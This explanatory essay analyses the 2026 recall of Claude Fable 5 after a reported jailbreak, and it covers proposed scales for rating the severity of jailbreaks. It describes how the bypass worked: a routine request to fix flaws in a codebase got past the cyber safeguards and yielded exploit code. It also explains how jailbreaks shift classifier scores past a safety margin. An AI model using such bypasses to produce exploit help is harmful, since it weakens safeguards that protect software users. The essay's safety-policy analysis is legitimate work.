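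## The recall of Claude Fable 5 and the rating of jailbreaks

In June 2026 an order from the US government led Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced public model three days after releasing it, apparently because of one reported jailbreak. The method was easy to find and copy, so there was little doubt about the first two premises. The government and Anthropic disagreed mainly about the fifth premise, that the method let people do harm they could not have done otherwise. Based on the published evidence, Anthropic was probably right that it did not, but the company has not reported the test that would have come closest to settling this.

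### From release to return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against cyberattacks and biological misuse. Mythos 5 lacked the strictest of these, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, and only a small number of trusted organisations could use it, as part of Project Glasswing. A jailbreak that defeated all of Fable 5's safeguards would therefore have given the public roughly what Anthropic had reserved for those organisations.

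On Thursday evening Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon's role is surprising because it is a major investor in Anthropic. The company has said little about that role, but a spokesperson told Axios that governments often ask the company for advice on security risks and that it does not share the details.

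Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 pm and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 pm, and users had lost access to Fable by about 10 pm.

The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that Lutnick required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world. This was a per-actor control, not an order to withdraw the models completely. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, and many of its own staff were foreign nationals, so it suspended both models for everyone. The per-actor control became in effect a capability limit, which lasted about 18 days.

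Mythos 5 came back first, after Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the model's licence requirement on 26 June, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but it was presumably easier to release because the government could approve its users by name. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick wrote on X that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*.

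### What the government objected to

In stating the government's reason, Lutnick mentioned the risk that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The government did not cite a jailbreak as its reason, and the link to Amazon's report comes from Anthropic and from journalists' anonymous sources.

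A senior official and a source familiar with the government's thinking put much of the blame on how Anthropic reacted. The official said the company's handling of the vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The source told Axios that the order would never have come if Anthropic had "moved to fix or pause access" instead of dismissing the problem as isolated.

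Anthropic objected to a stricter standard than that, under which one narrow jailbreak was enough to recall a model with hundreds of millions of users. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the night of the order, said that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, so the same standard would essentially halt all new releases by the leading developers.

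The claim about safeguards is well supported, since by the end of 2025 UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it had tested. If any known jailbreak were grounds for recall, nearly every model on the market would have been recalled. But if the unnamed source is right, the government wanted a developer to fix a reported flaw quickly or suspend the model until it was fixed, which a developer could do without a perfect safeguard.

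The government also did not apply its standard to everyone. An official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they fell short of Mythos's level, and that any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration. In June this affected one company, but it would affect others as they caught up, and may have already begun to. On 26 June another developer limited its newest models to a small group of partners at the government's request, as Mondaq reports. The developer called this a short-term step.

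The episode is imperfect evidence of how a government would treat the same jailbreak at another company. Earlier in 2026 the administration had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to The Straits Times, export-control experts also doubted that the department had the authority to issue the order, because customers use these models remotely and the regulations do not cover remote access.

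### How much the bypass added

Most of the public description of Amazon's report comes from Anthropic. In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic wrote that the method was essentially to ask Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, and that this had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, adds that in one case Fable also produced code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability.

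Anthropic then gave the same problems to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities described in Amazon's report. Every model that Anthropic tested on the exploit could reproduce the demonstration. Anthropic names eight of these models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which is small and fairly old. If these results are correct, the outputs in Amazon's report gave an attacker nothing that weaker models couldn't provide, and the fifth premise fails for those outputs.

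Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security and an outside expert who had read the report, agreed. She told Axios that the researchers had found vulnerabilities by asking the questions that ordinary defenders would ask, and she considered the government's response far out of proportion to the report. On 14 June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, though it is unclear how many had seen Amazon's findings.

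These comparisons cover only the examples that Amazon's researchers tried. Someone else could have used the same request on software whose flaws only a model like Mythos can find. Anthropic says that the technique did not expose any capability unique to Mythos, but a direct test would be more convincing. The company could have used the technique on difficult targets and compared the results with those of Mythos 5, much as OpenAI ran a jailbroken GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym to see how much ability it had lost. Neither of Anthropic's two posts on the recall reports such a test.

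The uncertainty on 12 June may have justified a short pause. Let *p* be the probability that a bypass gives attackers serious help, *h* the harm per day if it does, and *v* the value per day of the model's legitimate use. A pause prevents more than it costs as long as

$$p \times h > v$$

Suppose the model does $20 million of good a day and a serious bypass would cause $1 billion of harm a day. Pausing the model is then worthwhile if *p* is above 2%. An official who has just heard from Amazon and five other companies might reasonably put *p* at 10%. After learning that eight weaker models can do the same thing, the official might lower *p* to below 1%, in which case the pause should end.

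The figures are invented, but the comparison with weaker models is quick to make, and Anthropic said on the day of the order that it had already checked GPT-5.5. An independent tester could probably have repeated the check within days, so a pause of a few days looks defensible. An 18-day pause is harder to defend unless the government had evidence it has not made public.

### The new classifier and the safety margin

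Before Fable returned, Anthropic trained a classifier to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and that the remaining answers are not detailed enough to help an attacker. Anthropic also reports that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

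A script that kept retrying would eventually get one of the remaining answers, but it would also leave a trail of blocked attempts. Since releasing Fable, Anthropic has required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days, partly to study jailbreaks. It could therefore probably notice a copied method that failed this often.

Anthropic passes each blocked request to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that could identify the same vulnerabilities and reproduce the same exploit. Unless Opus refuses the request, the user may therefore get much the same answer as before. So if Anthropic is right about the uplift, the new classifier prevented very little harm from the reported technique. The classifier is mainly useful in case Anthropic is wrong, since Opus would presumably do worse than Fable on the hard targets that Amazon did not try. It also flags more harmless requests during routine coding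 and debugging, though Anthropic does not say how many more.

Anthropic had already designed its classifiers to block some requests that are probably benign but resemble dangerous ones. It calls this band of requests the safety margin. Suppose, as a simplification, that every request has a danger score from 0 to 100 and that real harm begins at 70. A perfect classifier could block only requests that score 70 or above. Real classifiers make mistakes, so the developer blocks everything from 40 up, and the requests from 40 up to 70 are the safety margin.

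If a jailbreak makes every request look 20 points safer, a harmless request at 50 looks like a 30 and gets through. The classifier still blocks a harmful request at 80, because it looks like a 60. A jailbreak must lower scores by more than 30 points to let any harmful request through. If the developer starts blocking at 30 instead, a jailbreak must lower scores by more than 40 points, but the classifier also refuses harmless requests that score between 30 and 40.

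Anthropic gave Fable a much larger margin than it gave any earlier model. It classifies every jailbreak of Fable reported by the end of June as minor, meaning that the jailbreak reached only the margin. It distinguishes these from narrow harmful jailbreaks and universal ones. Nobody had reported a universal jailbreak of Fable by then, and FAR.AI found none when it searched that summer.

A margin helps only against jailbreaks that shift a request by a limited amount. Its width makes no difference if a jailbreak stops the classifier from recognising danger at all. Anthropic's margin also includes useful work. In a later post, Anthropic says it largely overlaps with "low-risk dual use", which includes scanning publicly accessible systems and finding flaws that other models can already find. Defenders do this work more than attackers do, and Fable's classifiers still block a large fraction of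 it.

Security professionals may find Fable frustrating because Anthropic also blocks higher-risk work such as penetration testing, in which a company hires someone to break into its own systems. According to the same post, Anthropic expects to keep blocking this work until it has better ways to limit it to people it knows to be legitimate. The wide margin applied to everyone is thus partly a substitute for verified access, and it restricts people who would be allowed to do this work if Anthropic could verify them.

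### Two scales for jailbreaks

The government and Anthropic argued about whether the bypass was serious without an agreed definition of "serious." Anthropic proposed one when Fable returned, and soon afterwards published a draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* notes that the scale is modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which companies use to rate flaws in ordinary software.

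In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic and Amazon, released version 1.0 of a similar Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that the Forum advises against relying on the framework yet. Kumari's *Explained* reports that the Forum will test it on different jailbreaks and is taking comments until 21 December.

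Both scales cover only cyberattacks and use nearly the same four criteria. The lowest and highest scores in the table come from the Forum's scale, as Tom's Hardware describes them.

| Criterion | Score of 0 | Score of 3 | Premise it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing tools or models | About as capable as the model with no safeguards | Fifth: the use adds harm |
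| Capability scope (Anthropic: breadth) | Works for one action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack without redesign | Second, in part: copiers need not adapt it |
| Ease of deployment (Anthropic: ease of weaponization) | An expert has to steer it | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort | Second: others can use it without the finder's skill |
| Ease of discovery (Anthropic: discoverability) | Takes a great deal of money, special access or infrastructure | Anyone can look it up | First: someone will find it; also whether copiers can get it |

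The Forum groups the first two criteria as severity and the last two as likelihood, and adds the scores to get a rating from low to critical. Anthropic also adds its scores, to get one of five levels from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors may raise the level this total gives, for example if a narrow jailbreak has produced a severe new flaw in widely used software, but they may not lower it.

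Capability gain has a special status in both. In Anthropic's draft, a score of zero ends the assessment at CJS-0, whatever the other scores would have been. The Forum treats it as both a floor and a ceiling for the rest. The earlier formula for total harm helps to explain why. Taking logarithms turns its product into a sum:

$$\log H \approx \log N + \log r + \log T + \log u$$

If each point on a scale stands for a multiple, adding points multiplies the underlying quantities, which is roughly what a rating should do. But when the uplift *u* is zero, the total harm *H* is zero, however large the other factors are. Zero has no logarithm, so a sum of ordinary scores cannot represent this case, and the scale needs a separate rule for it. The other criteria don't need one; for example, a jailbreak that scores zero for discovery still has at least one user, the person who found it.

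Capability gain also depends on when the jailbreak occurs. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw that month would have rated as severe, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would now rate zero because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

### A public jailbreak and a secret one

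Two invented cases show what the special rule does. In the first, someone posts a jailbreak on a popular forum. Anyone can paste it to get many kinds of help with hacking, all of which several unguarded models already give. In the second, a team of experts spends months developing a jailbreak that unlocks nearly all of a leading model's ability to find and exploit flaws. It takes skill to use, and only the team knows about it.

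| Forum criterion | Posted jailbreak | Secret jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | 3 |
| Capability scope | 3 | 2 |
| Ease of deployment | 3 | 1 |
| Ease of discovery | 3 | 0 |
| Simple sum | 9 | 6 |

Simply adding the scores would rank the posted jailbreak well above the secret one, although the posted one adds no harm. If capability gain sets a ceiling on the rating, the posted jailbreak drops to the bottom of the scale. If capability gain sets a floor, it should keep the secret jailbreak's low scores for deployment and discovery from lowering its rating too far. The posted jailbreak satisfies the first two of the six premises and fails the fifth, while the secret one satisfies the first and fifth and fails the second.

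The secret jailbreak may not stay secret. If a team member posts it, ease of discovery rises overnight from 0 to 3, and the sum from 6 to 9. If somebody then builds software that applies it automatically, ease of deployment may also rise to 3, bringing the sum to 11, even though the model and the flaw have not changed. Copying can follow within a day, as it mostly did in Tensor Trust, so a developer that waits for the score to rise before starting a repair may be too late.

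A discovery score is therefore a poor reason to postpone a repair. It would be safer to rate each secret jailbreak twice, once under current conditions and once as if it had leaked, and to plan the repair by the second rating. The first rating would still be useful for deciding whether to suspend the model until the repair is made.

A further problem with Anthropic's version of this criterion is that it gives a zero both to a technique that takes months of specialist work and to one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. Confidentiality stops people from copying a method, but not from finding it independently. If Anthropic's description is right, Amazon's researchers got past Fable's safeguards by asking it to fix the flaws in some code, which programmers ask AI models to do every day. If that request had unlocked anything dangerous, Amazon's silence would have been little protection.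 Anthropic does give the top score to a technique so easy to find that it might as well be public, but the draft does not specify which rule applies when a technique fits both.

### What a rating leaves out

Neither scale has a criterion for the fourth premise, that enough people want the harm. This omission matters less for computer crime than for other harms, because many people are willing to carry out attacks. The Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks* (2026) describes an alert about ARTEX, free software that uses language models to automate hacking. By early November 2026, researchers had found more than 1,600 exposed ARTEX control consoles. Some probably belong to legitimate testers, and one person may run several, but a jailbreak that improved such software would still have plenty of users.

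The omission would matter far more if somebody extended the scales to other harms. "Nudify" apps could already make pictures like the millions that users made with Grok, so a strict assessor might have scored Grok's capability gain as zero and considered nothing else. But the fact that people could have used another tool is a poor guide to whether they would have, if it took more effort. The extra effort matters much less to a determined hacker, who will find the other tool.

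Measuring gain against other available models also creates a problem that no single developer can solve. Suppose five models all give the same dangerous help once jailbroken. Each developer can truthfully say that a jailbreak of its own model adds nothing, since the other four still give the same help, and score it zero. Fixing one model would achieve little, but fixing all five would remove the help entirely. The Forum would be a natural place to agree on joint fixes, because its members run several of the models in question.

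In Anthropic's draft, the third premise, how long the method keeps working, counts only as a reason to raise the level when a jailbreak has no near-term repair. Neither scale has a criterion for the sixth premise, although the same jailbreak is less dangerous on a service that identifies its users and keeps records than on one that does neither. Leaving this out may be sensible if the purpose is to compare jailbreaks, but it is a reason not to decide on a recall from the rating alone. The government would also need to know how fast the developer can repair the flaw and what users would lose while the model is unavailable.

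A common scale would not have ended the argument in June either. Anthropic would have scored the capability gain of Amazon's bypass as zero, which gives CJS-0. An official who believed that the bypass opened up part of Mythos would have scored the gain high, and probably ease of weaponization and discoverability too, since the request was so simple. The two ratings would have been near opposite ends of the scale because of one disputed fact, whether the bypass added any capability.

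Who assigns the scores therefore matters as much as the criteria. A scale that developers both write and apply still has the conflict of interest that Barton-Cooper criticises. Anthropic has since promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks and to share its new safeguards for independent testing. If it also shared the jailbreaks, government testers could run them on hard targets and score the capability gain themselves.
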